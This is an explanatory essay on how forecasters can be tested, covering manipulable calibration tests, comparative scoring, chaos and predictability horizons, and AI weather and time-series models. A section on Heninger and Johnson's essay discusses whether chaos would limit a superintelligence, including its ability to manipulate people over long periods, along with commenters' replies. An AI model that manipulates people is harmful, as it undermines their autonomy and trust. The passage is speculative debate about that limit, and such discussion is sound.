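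In 2008 Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests with no fixed length, provided that any failure becomes apparent after finitely many outcomes. The same year, Eran Shmaya removed that requirement for prequential tests that use an infinite sequence of outcomes, as long as the tester allows every possible process and the test satisfies a technical condition (Borel measurability). More data alone therefore do not solve the problem.

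The third assumption is hard to give up when nobody knows how predictable a quantity is. Suppose a tester passes anyone whose average Brier score is below some threshold. If the events are tosses of a fair coin, nobody can expect better than 0.25, so a threshold that lets experts pass must be slightly above that. But anyone who always says 50 percent will then pass, whatever the outcomes. A threshold of 0.15 would fail the ignorant forecaster, but also experts on quantities that are mostly chance.

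### Asking for more or assuming more

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) drop the second assumption in *A Nonmanipulable Test*. Before any outcome arrives, the forecaster must submit a complete theory, which gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history, including histories that never occur. A complete theory for 30 days of rain or no rain contains more than a billion probabilities.

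The tester starts with an infinite list of sequences, chosen so that every possible finite history is the start of some sequence on the list. For each sequence, the tester uses the theory to find a day late enough that the outcomes are very unlikely to match the sequence until then and depart from it afterwards. The tester chooses the days so that these probabilities add up to at most 1/2ᵏ, and repeats the procedure for every whole number k. If, for every k, the outcomes depart this late from a sequence on the list, the tester rejects the theory. A true theory has zero probability of failing. But whatever random method an ignorant forecaster uses to choose a theory, there are sequences of outcomes on which the theory is certain to fail.

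This result is weaker than it may seem. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. The sequences that expose the forecaster form a large set in a topological sense, which does not determine how probable they are. For any finite list of processes, the forecaster can still choose theories in a way that makes passing nearly certain if one of those processes generates the outcomes. The basic test also needs infinitely many outcomes, although a modified version can reject a theory after finitely many.

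Another way to distinguish informed forecasters from ignorant ones is to weaken the third assumption by restricting the possible processes. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of rain is the same every day, independently of other days, and the expert claims to know that chance. The tester can then demand the same forecast every day and compare it with the long-run frequency, which an ignorant forecaster would have to guess.

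The problem returns under a slightly weaker restriction, which requires only that the process be exchangeable. A process is exchangeable if the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. Sandroni and Shmaya construct a prequential test for exchangeable processes that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing, but it requires infinite data. The impossibility result still holds for any finite amount of data. The minimax argument works here because a mixture of exchangeable processes is also exchangeable, whereas a mixture of coins with different known biases is not a coin with a known bias.

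Limits on computing power might also help separate informed forecasters from ignorant ones. Olszewski and Sandroni cite a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by doing very demanding computations.

### Comparing rivals

The impossibility theorems above concern strategic forecasters who take a pass-or-fail test alone. They do not imply that an ignorant forecaster can match an informed rival's score. Suppose each day's chance of rain is either 10 or 90 percent, with equal probability and independently of the past, and only the expert knows which. The expert's expected Brier score is 0.09. A forecaster without the expert's knowledge cannot expect a score below 0.25, even by randomising. A test needs fewer than 20 days of forecasts to detect this difference with the usual 80 percent power.

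Comparing two forecasters avoids the threshold problem because both face the same noise. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2008) proposed a test that compares the probabilities the two gave to the outcomes that occurred. It uses the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is the difference between the forecasters' total logarithmic scores. If one forecaster knows the true process, either the test is likely to identify that forecaster or the other's forecasts are also close to the truth.

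Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, turn this ratio into a ranking between 0 and 1. In their example, a fair coin toss determines whether it rains each day. One forecaster always gives a 60 percent chance of rain, and the other always gives 10 percent. If it rains on five of the first ten days, the outcomes are 135 times as probable under the first forecast, so the first forecaster gets a rank of 0.993. Both forecasters are wrong about the chance of rain, and the rank shows only that the first is much less wrong than the second.

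Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart (2008) developed cross-calibration, a comparative version of calibration. The tester groups the days by the forecasts of both forecasters and compares the forecasts with the observed frequency in each group. In the alternating sequence, suppose a rival correctly says 0 on odd days and 100 percent on even days. The forecaster who always says 50 percent then fails, because the frequency is 0 in one group and 100 percent in the other. The tester did not have to choose to check odd and even days separately, because the rival's forecasts provided the grouping. Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who states the true probabilities passes whatever the others do, and that when such an expert is present, an ignorant forecaster can pass only for a topologically small set of processes.

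These results depend on having a suitable rival. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) cites a proof by Olszewski and Sandroni that two ignorant forecasters can independently pass a comparative test, even with unlimited data. Forecasts may also be too similar to compare. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) shows that a test must sometimes be inconclusive if it never prefers the wrong forecaster. One example is two forecasters who differ for a few days and then always agree.

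Both forecasters should commit to their forecasts before either forecast is revealed. Hart mentions a later result, which Foster and Hart call "calibeating", in which a forecaster beats a rival's Brier score by the amount of the rival's miscalibration. One way to do this is to take the rival's forecast and replace it with how often the event occurred after the same forecast in the past. The forecaster using this method may then get the better score without adding any knowledge of the weather.

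### Contracts that charlatans decline

A tester can also use payments to make forecasters reveal whether they are informed. Barreras and Riascos propose paying each forecaster the rival's Brier score minus their own, plus a small bonus. Suppose the bonus is 0.01, and an ignorant forecaster thinks the true probability could be 30 or 70 percent. The safest forecast is 50 percent. If the rival knows the true probability, this forecast has an expected score 0.04 worse than the rival's, so the expected payment is −0.03. An informed forecaster can expect at least 0.01 whatever the rival forecasts.

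The contract can work with a single outcome because the tester learns from whether the forecaster accepts it, which happens before the outcome. But it deters only ignorant forecasters who judge it by the worst case and believe that their rival may be informed. Two ignorant forecasters who give the same forecast will both collect the bonus.

In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) define expertise as the ability to find things out. Under their contract, forecasters receive a fixed sum, name the outcome they think least likely, and pay a penalty if it occurs. In their example, one theory gives an event a 75 percent chance, another gives it 25 percent, and a pilot study points to the correct theory three times in four. For someone who considers the theories equally likely, the study reduces the chance of paying the penalty from 50 to 37.5 percent. Suppose the payment is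 45, the penalty is 100 and the study costs 5. An expert who can do the study expects to gain 2.5, while a charlatan who cannot do it expects to lose 5.

A charlatan who is certain of one theory would expect to gain 20, and so would accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if every expert would accept a contract, some charlatans would too. They also prove that if experts cannot acquire information, every charlatan would accept any contract that all experts would accept.

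### Can the probability of a single event be wrong?

Tomorrow happens only once, so nobody can measure how often it rains on that day. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) compares two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50 percent chance of rain. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time, so each day's chance of rain is either 0 or 100 percent. Nobody could use weather records to tell which of these worlds they were in.

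A deterministic chaotic system is like the second world, but forecasters may be able to measure part of its starting state. Suppose a system starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it, discarding any whole part. Before each doubling, we check whether the number is at least one half. The answers are the binary digits of the starting number, so someone who has measured the first ten digits knows the first ten answers. If the eleventh digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given what they know, they should forecast 50 percent for the eleventh answer. Someone who has also measured the eleventh digit should forecast 0 or 100 percent.

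The probability is right or wrong relative to the information obtainable at the time, as with an election whose votes are already in the box. However, that information does not always determine a single probability. Roth and colleagues discuss a life insurer estimating the chance that Alice will die within a year. The insurer could use the death rate for people of her age and sex, or also consider her blood pressure, weight or job, and each choice may give a different answer. If the insurer includes everything known about Alice, she will be the only person in the group. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a group the reference class problem.

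Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask for something testable instead. Their criterion is that nobody within specified limits on computation should be able to tell real outcomes from outcomes generated with the model's probabilities. Let i be a case, o its real outcome and õ an outcome drawn at random using the model's probability for i. The model passes if every procedure A in a chosen collection satisfies

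|Pr[A accepts (i, o)] − Pr[A accepts (i, õ)]| ≤ ε.

For example, a medical board might receive patients' files with either their real five-year survival or survival simulated from a model's forecasts. The test becomes stricter if the board can also see each patient's forecast, stricter still if it can query the model about other patients, and strictest if it can read the model's code. When the board sees the forecasts but has no other access to the model, the criterion is closely related to multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many subgroups.

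This is more demanding than passing one of Sandroni's tests, where the ignorant forecaster only has to do as well as an expert would under the process where experts do worst. The simulated outcomes here must resemble those of the actual process. But Dwork and colleagues note that a model can meet this standard and still be wrong. If the real outcomes are deterministic but no feasible computation can predict them better than a coin toss, a model that assigns a probability of 50 percent every time passes, though new measurements may later show that it is wrong.

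Roth and colleagues show how a disagreement between two models can reveal an error. Suppose the models' forecasts differ by more than ε on a share α of all cases. Divide these cases into those where the first model's forecast is higher and those where the second's is. At least one group contains a share of α/2 or more, and in that group the models' average forecasts differ by more than ε. The observed frequency cannot be close to both averages, so at least one model is wrong by ε/2 or more. Shifting that model's forecasts by the average error in the group improves its Brier score over all cases by at least

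(α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8.

Suppose one model gives a 70 percent chance of rain and another gives 50 percent on the same 200 of 1,000 days, and it rains on 104 of those 200, or 52 percent. The first model's forecasts for those days were 18 points too high on average. Subtracting 18 points from them reduces the model's average Brier score over all 1,000 days by 0.0065. The tester can repeat the procedure with fresh data until the models agree on almost all cases. The process must end because each step lowers a score that cannot go below zero.

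*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes individual probabilities as unknowable but falsifiable. However, outcomes falsify a model's average forecast over a group, without showing that any particular forecast in the group was wrong. The reconciliation procedure guarantees agreement but not accuracy, since it changes nothing when two models both forecast 50 percent every day. Even after reconciliation, the models may still disagree about a few people, for whom Roth and colleagues suggest consulting a panel of experts or using the more favourable forecast. If two forecasters disagree only about one election, they have no group of cases over which to measure an average.

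## What can still be tested once a chaotic system is beyond prediction?

Small differences in a chaotic system's starting state grow exponentially, and nobody can measure that state exactly. Beyond a certain lead time, called the predictability horizon, forecasts of the particular course of events therefore do no better than the base rate. Past that horizon, forecasters can still make testable claims about how often each outcome occurs.

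### How fast errors grow

Let δ₀ be the error in the measured starting state. As long as the error is small, its size after time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

where the growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon

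T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because of the logarithm, halving the initial error extends the predictable period by (ln 2)/λ, however precise the measurement already was. In the doubling system described earlier, where each answer is one binary digit of the starting number, predicting 20 answers instead of 10 requires measuring that number about a thousand times more precisely.

AI Impacts works out the horizon for a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and separated from the others by a distance L of at least 5 cm. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d. It then hits the disk at a point where the angle of the surface differs by at least d/R radians. Reflection doubles this difference, so the ball leaves in a direction off by at least 2d/R. By the time it reaches the next disk, its path is off by at least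 2Ld/R, which is at least 5d.

The error therefore grows about fivefold per bounce, which corresponds to a λ of 1.6. If the initial error is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the diameter of an atom, the error after 12 bounces is 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball meant to hit the centre of the next disk may miss it. If the initial error is 0.1 mm, the same thing happens after three or four bounces. Making the initial error a million times smaller gains fewer than nine bounces.

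AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces of a pinball, but its limit is too strict because it takes an atom's diameter as the smallest error that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows. For an object as heavy as a pinball, the principle alone would allow an error as small as around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, although the thermal motion of atoms in the ball and disks would limit precision at a much larger scale. The exact limit makes little difference, since reducing the error to a ten-millionth of an atom's diameter would make only ten more bounces predictable.

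### Systems with many scales

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that the atmosphere has a finite forecast horizon however small the initial error is, whereas the formula implies that a small enough error can extend the horizon indefinitely. Errors in the position of a large storm system double about every three days, errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. More detailed measurements reduce the initial error, but the remaining error is at smaller scales, where it grows faster.

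Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a simple example. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast storm systems seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes adds only half as much time again, because errors on the newly included scale grow twice as fast. The next halving adds a quarter, and so on. Even with infinitely small boxes, the horizon is

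7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) call this limit "the real butterfly effect" to distinguish it from ordinary sensitivity to the starting state.

Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, express the same idea as an equation. They let the growth rate of an error E increase as the error shrinks:

(1/E) dE/dt = aE^(−β)

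where a and β are positive. Solving this for the time at which the error reaches the tolerance gives

T = (Δ^β − E₀^β)/(aβ).

If the initial error E₀ falls to zero, T rises only to Δ^β/(aβ). Brisch and Kantz estimated a and β by reading the points off a published graph of error growth in a US weather model. Measuring errors as a share of their maximum size, they got a = 0.1 per day and β = 0.63. The table compares the time these errors take to reach their maximum with the time taken by errors that double every three days.

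| Initial error | Errors always double in three days | Smaller errors grow faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 days | 12.2 days |
| 1% | 20 days | 15.0 days |
| 0.1% | 30 days | 15.7 days |
| 0 | no limit | 15.9 days |

The limit of 15.9 days is an extrapolation, because a weather model has a smallest scale and its data cannot show how errors grow below it. In real air, viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) explains that errors too small to affect even those eddies grow at a constant rate again, so in principle a forecaster could extend the horizon by measuring more precisely. But the paper's formula implies that, for typical winds, extending it by the time the largest eddies take to turn over once would require an initial error more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ times smaller than the wind speed. The random motion of air molecules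 makes such precision impossible.

Researchers disagree about whether a butterfly could set off a tornado, but the answer matters little for forecasting because weather services' measurement errors are far larger than a butterfly's effect. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng argue that a butterfly could not, because molecular friction dominates at such a small scale. Valadão and colleagues simulated disturbances of this kind in a simplified model of turbulence and found that they shrank at first and then grew, although they could become indistinguishable from thermal noise in between.

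### Testing the distribution of outcomes

Nobody can predict where a pinball will be after 30 bounces, but a forecaster might claim that 10 percent of balls launched in a certain way will stay between the disks for at least five bounces. A thousand launches would test this claim to within about two percentage points.

Weather services forecast distributions by running an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. Palmer gives 50 as a typical number. If it rains in 35 of the 50 runs, the forecast is a 70 percent chance of rain. The spread of the runs also shows how predictable the weather is that day, because the runs separate faster in some situations than in others. Far enough ahead, the runs of a good ensemble differ as much as the weather on 50 randomly chosen days from the same season, and the forecast becomes climatology.

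Testers can score an ensemble with the Brier score or, for a quantity such as temperature, the continuous ranked probability score. They can also check whether the real outcome looks like one more run. When the 50 forecast temperatures are sorted from lowest to highest, the observed temperature falls into one of 51 slots: below all the runs, between two neighbouring runs, or above them all. If the ensemble represents the uncertainty correctly, each slot is equally likely. A rank histogram, which shows how often the observation falls into each slot, should therefore be roughly flat.

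The shape of the histogram helps diagnose what is wrong with an ensemble. If the runs are too similar, too many observations fall in the two outermost slots. These should contain about 4 percent of observations, but they contain about 27 percent if the temperatures follow a bell curve and the ensemble's spread is half what it should be. If the runs are too varied, too many observations fall in the middle slots. If the forecasts are consistently too warm, too many fall at the cold end.

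A flat histogram is not evidence of skill, because an "ensemble" made up of the temperatures on the same date in 50 past years will also produce one if the climate is stable. Calibration in general has the same weakness.

Another check is to compare the ensemble's spread with its error. If the outcome behaves like one more run, the expected squared error of the average of M runs is

s²(1 + 1/M)

where s² is the variance of the runs. With 50 runs and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the typical error should be about 2.02 °C. A tester can group forecasts by their spread and check that the errors are about three times as large when the spread is 3 °C as when it is 1 °C. The climatological ensemble usually fails this check, because its spread does not depend on the current weather. The comparison needs many days, since the average of the runs may happen to be exactly right even when they are far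 apart.

Finally, the tester can compare the forecasts with climatology at each lead time. The horizon is the lead time at which their advantage disappears. Beyond it, a single realistic run has twice the expected squared error of climatology, because the run is effectively a random day from the right season. If temperatures have variance σ² around the seasonal average, the expected squared difference between two random days is 2σ², whereas always forecasting the average, which requires no model, has an expected squared error of σ².

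Meteorologists often measure forecast skill with the anomaly correlation, r, the correlation between forecast and observed departures from the seasonal average. They usually consider a forecast useful if r is at least 0.6. If the forecast and observed departures both have variance σ², the forecast's expected squared error is 2σ²(1 − r). Predicting the seasonal average gives an expected squared error of σ², so the forecast does better only when r is above 0.5.

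### Starting states fitted to later weather

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, produced runs that followed the real weather for much longer than two weeks. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, and 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each starting time, they ran the model, compared the result with the weather of the following 14 days, and calculated how to adjust the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times. At ten days, the squared error was on average 86 percent lower than in runs from the original starting states, and at least 77 percent lower in every case.

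For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. For a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns, the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant for 33 days. Significance is a weak standard here because it required a correlation of only 0.32. At that level, a run with realistic variability has a squared error 36 percent higher than a forecast of the seasonal average. The run still contains some information, because a forecaster could shrink its departures from the seasonal average towards zero and get an error about 10 percent lower than that of the average itself.

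None of these runs was a forecast, because finding the starting states required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim present the runs as proof that such states exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time. In the doubling system, the existence of such a state doesn't make the answers predictable. Any 30 answers are the binary digits of some starting number, and anyone who has seen the answers can write that number down. But if instruments can measure only ten digits, no forecaster can do better than chance on the other 20 answers.

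The weather result is less trivial than that. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather, and that state contains only about 1.6 percent as many numbers as the data for those 32 days. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in weather data. They also made physical sense, because they strengthened the circulation of air between the tropics and subtropics, which other evidence suggests the original data underestimate.

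But much of the improvement seems to come from compensating for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim put the same adjusted starting states into Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, the squared error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. Some of the difference may be technical, since Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two moments that GraphCast starts from and needs data on a finer grid. The adjustments also didn't yield a general correction for other days, since adding their average to every original starting state reduced GraphCast's error by only 1 to 2 percent.

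The runs fitted to 14 days of weather stayed more accurate than the original ones until about day 30. Even though the fitting used no weather after day 14, the later accuracy is not evidence that day 20 was predictable from day 0, because anyone who knows the weather up to day 14 can forecast day 20 with an ordinary six-day forecast.

### Accurate models without the butterfly effect

A model can also make good forecasts while misrepresenting how errors grow. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AI weather models with models that solve the equations of physics. When the initial differences between runs were made a thousand times smaller, the differences in the physics-based models grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so the greater precision extended the predictable period only slightly. The AI models were still chaotic,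 but small differences in them grew no faster than large ones, so they lacked the real butterfly effect.

Tobias Selz and George Craig had found this in Pangu-Weather in 2023. Testing forecasts against the weather would not have revealed it, because both kinds of model behave similarly when the initial differences are as large as today's measurement errors.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing effect to AI weather models' training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest processes. To test this, they used a simple mathematical system in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained one AI model on the full data and another on only the slow variables at longer intervals. The second model forecast the slow variables about seven times better. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones, without the rapid error growth they cause.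 Errors in its slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the system itself.

Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It comes in four versions, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each version on its own and measured how long the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6. The 24-hour version stayed above it for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days, although errors in the 1-hour version grew much more like those in a physics-based model. This comparison is less clean than the one with the simple system because the 1-hour version has to process its own output 24 times as often, which gives its mistakes more chances to accumulate. It also produces too much variation at the smallest scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not go as far as calling its error growth the real butterfly effect.

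They also trained models to work out past weather from the present. One was accurate for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart. A physics-based model cannot do this because friction amplifies errors when time is reversed, and the calculation quickly fails. The AI model can do it because it has learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

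A good score therefore does not show that a model's mechanism is correct. Ranking the four versions of Pangu-Weather by accuracy would select the one whose errors behave least like the atmosphere's. That version is the right one for deciding whether to harvest crops next week, but a poor one for estimating how much a new network of weather stations would extend the forecast horizon. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also ask whether the missing small-scale physics helps explain why AI models predict unprecedented extremes poorly. Such extremes are rare in any record used for verification.

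GraphCast does not show the rapid growth of small errors either, which affects how to interpret the 30-day runs. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have little influence on large-scale weather, in which case this omission matters little. If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, GraphCast may instead be following a system that is more predictable than the atmosphere. Forecasts made in advance could settle the question. If someone found good starting states using only earlier data, ordinary verification would show skill well beyond two weeks.

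### Copying the past

Simulated chaotic systems are useful for testing AI forecasters because a computer can generate as much data as needed, and that data is unlikely to have been used to train the forecaster. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems*, tested Chronos, a general-purpose model for forecasting time series, on 135 systems with three to six variables each, from fields such as neuroscience and astrophysics. Chronos received 512 successive values of one variable, covering about 17 Lyapunov times, and had to predict the next 10 Lyapunov times without training on that system.

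The larger versions of Chronos stayed accurate for up to about one Lyapunov time and performed better than all but one of the models that Zhang and Gilpin had trained on the systems themselves. Even after Chronos's forecasts diverged from a system's actual trajectory, they preserved many of its long-run statistical properties. This seems to suggest that Chronos had captured something about the underlying dynamics.

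However, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) noticed that Chronos often just copied from the data it had received. In *Context Parroting*, they turned this copying into a forecasting method. It searches the record for the passage most like the latest few values and copies whatever came next. With 512 values to copy from, this method beat Chronos and five other large models, both in short-term accuracy and in matching the long-run distribution. It needed about a millionth of Chronos's computing time. Chronos did better when the record was shorter, and two of the other models had slightly smaller errors on a test with turbulent flow.

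A forecast copied from past data eventually repeats itself, which a chaotic system never does. The forecast can still match the system's long-run distribution because a long enough stretch of past data has nearly the right statistics. Copying is therefore a baseline for chaotic systems, as climatology is for weather, and a model that cannot beat it has provided no evidence that it has learned how the system works. Zhang and Gilpin recommend testing models on tasks that copying cannot do, such as inferring a hidden parameter or predicting how the system will behave under new conditions.

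How well copying works depends on the dimension d of the set of states the system keeps returning to. In a record of length N, the distance to the best match shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes a record four times as long if d is 2, but about a million times as long if d is 20. For the global atmosphere, Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting from similar past weather would require 10³⁰ years of records. AI weather models succeed with about 40 years of data, so their success cannot come from copying whole weather maps.

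Giving a model very little data also makes copying less useful. Yao and Jiang (2026), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, gave models only about one Lyapunov time of data and asked for forecasts several times as long. Their method, which combines a language model with a reconstruction of the system's state, outperformed nine others.

### When the statistics drift

Forecasting a distribution works only if the past is a guide to that distribution. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two kinds of chaos in which the past may not be a guide. In non-stationary chaos, the system's statistics change unpredictably. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into one of several patterns of behaviour, depending on how it starts.

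Suppose a region alternates between wet periods, when it rains on 60 percent of days, and dry periods, when it rains on 20 percent. Each period lasts about ten years, and nobody can predict when it will end. A forecaster with records from one wet period has about 3,650 days of data. If the days within a period are independent, the forecaster can estimate the frequency of rain in that period to within about two percentage points. But a forecast of 60 percent will be 40 points too high once the dry period begins. To test a claim about how often the periods alternate, we would need to observe many periods, which could take centuries no matter how often we measured the rain.

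The checks on ensembles have the same limitation. A flat rank histogram from the wet period shows only that the ensemble represented the uncertainty correctly during that period. The more Zhang and Gilpin made the systems' statistics drift in their 2024 tests, the worse Chronos's forecasts became. Copying also depends on stable statistics, since it assumes that what followed a pattern before will follow it again.

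Some changes in the statistics are less harmful. Forecasters can include a steady trend, like the one in European summers discussed earlier, in the baseline and test whether their methods improve on that baseline. Heninger and Johnson note that some patterns also persist in very complicated chaos, such as how a turbulent fluid's energy is distributed among eddies of different sizes.

### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

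Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue against the assumption that a superintelligence could do practically anything. They define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily great cognitive ability that must still obey the laws of physics. It could not eliminate uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which chaos would amplify until it affected visible events, and no amount of thinking would recover the lost information. They conclude that intelligence brings diminishing returns wherever chaos is important.

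Heninger and Johnson suggest that people may be unpredictable in the same way. Individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and if the whole brain amplifies uncertainty at the atomic scale, some human behaviour is impossible to predict. That might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people over long periods. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain does this, so the argument about manipulation is much more speculative than the one about pinball.

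Chaos does limit how far ahead a system can be predicted, but the existence of a limit does not show how close humans already are to it. In the pinball example, a player whose aim is accurate to 0.1 mm can predict three bounces, and one whose aim is accurate to the width of an atom can predict nearly 12. Brisch and Kantz put the horizon of current weather forecasts at around ten days and the limit at 15 or 16. Predictions can still improve in both cases, though each further step is harder than the last.

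In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter argues that an AI could be far more capable than humanity without being omniscient. The commenter's example is an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion exceptionally able people, each thinking at 100 times normal speed.

Another commenter objects that intelligence is mainly the ability to bring about outcomes rather than predict them. People cope with unpredictable weather by preparing for whatever may happen. AI Impacts itself observes that expert pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for the parts of the board where its motion is predictable.

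Chaos can make a system easier to control, because small pushes have large effects. Suppose a player could nudge the ball before every bounce, leaving an error of 1 mm each time. The error would grow to about 5 mm by the next disk, and the next nudge would reduce it to 1 mm again. The player could keep this up indefinitely without predicting more than one bounce ahead or needing anything like atomic precision.

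Other commenters reply that this works only while the player can keep observing and correcting the ball. If contact is lost, the errors start growing again. Control is also harder when there are opponents, who can correct for the interference or base their decisions on random numbers that the other side can't predict. One commenter suggests that if a manipulator needed constant contact to influence someone, a retreat into nature might break the influence. Another points out that ordinary people already manipulate each other successfully without being able to predict exactly what their victims will think. On balance, chaos is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could foresee distant events in detail, but only weak evidence that it could not achieve its goals.

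The limit also affects which questions could reveal superior forecasting ability. A superintelligence could predict the ball's position after 30 bounces no better than a competent statistician who had watched many games, so their scores would not distinguish them. A question about the eighth bounce would be a much better test, because answering it requires knowing the ball's starting position to within about 50 nanometres. That is far beyond an ordinary player but does not require atomic precision.

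## How can an unpredictable outcome be told from a badly predicted one?

Physicists can use the laws of motion to estimate roughly how many bounces of a pinball anyone could predict, but nobody has such equations for hit songs, school grades or wars. If every forecaster averages about 0.25 on a set of yes-or-no questions, a tester cannot tell from the scores alone whether the events were coin tosses or the forecasters all missed something. To find out, the tester needs an estimate of the noise that does not depend on how well anyone forecast.

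### Running the same history several times

The most direct method is to start several copies of a world in the same state and measure how much their outcomes differ. If an event has true probability q, two independent copies disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the noise term in the Brier score. If pairs of copies disagree on 42 percent of questions, the noise averages 0.21, and nobody who knows only the starting state can expect a Brier score below that. For a numerical quantity, the noise is half the average squared difference between two copies.

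In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran two experiments in which 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned each person in this second group to one of eight "worlds", which all started with zero downloads and kept separate counts.

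The same songs had different success in different worlds. Some variation would occur even without social influence, because no two groups have the same tastes. Salganik and colleagues therefore compared the variation between worlds with the variation between random halves of the group that saw no counts, and found that songs' market shares differed more between worlds. The differences were larger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of in a random grid. Quality, measured by a song's popularity among people who saw no counts, also affected success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

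Salganik and colleagues conclude that prediction in such markets is limited "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". This is slightly too strong, since someone who knew every participant's taste and the order in which they would arrive might have predicted much more. But nobody could have known these things before the website assigned people to worlds, so the limit applies to forecasts made at the start.

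The main weakness of this method is that few systems are practical to copy. Researchers can't rerun an election, for example. The measured limit also applies only to the copied system. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and reviews, and this would make success harder to predict. But a record company knows its own advertising budget, which might make success easier to predict.

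### Cases with the same inputs

Where nobody can rerun history, a tester can look for cases that started alike and measure how much their outcomes vary. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, express this as

F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R²

where S is a product's success and Q is everything about the product and its setting that affects its chances. F is the share of the variance in success that remains among products with the same Q. R² is the share that a perfect forecaster could account for, so it is 1 if luck plays no part and 0 if success is pure luck.

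Real cases are seldom alike in every way that matters, and 20 yes-or-no facts are enough to divide cases into more than a million possible groups. Martin and colleagues therefore combined real forecasts with a simulation, in which they could repeat a case exactly.

For the real forecasts, a model predicted how often users would retweet each of 852 million tweets from February 2015, all containing links to popular English-language websites. The model could use only information available before each tweet. With information about the content alone, including how often people had already retweeted the same link, R² stayed below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave an R² of almost 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets the user's past tweets had received raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the 183 million tweets with complete data. Further information made little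 difference.

The simulated network had 7 million users. Anyone who received a tweet passed it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability, which determined how infectious the tweet was. Martin and colleagues ran 1,000 cascades for each combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of infectiousness, or 8 billion in total. The 1,000 cascades in each set had identical inputs, so any variation among them was noise.

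If all tweets were equally infectious, a forecaster who knew the infectiousness and the starting user could reach an R² of at most 0.93. If infectiousness varied by 15 percent, the maximum would fall to 0.60, even if the forecaster still knew each tweet's exact value. This is surprising because known differences between products usually make their success easier to predict. Martin and colleagues suggest that the most infectious tweets start larger cascades, whose sizes also vary much more.

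Errors in estimating infectiousness reduced accuracy further. In one set of simulations, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error rose from 20 to 30 percent. Unlike the loss from noise, this loss could in principle be avoided with better estimates.

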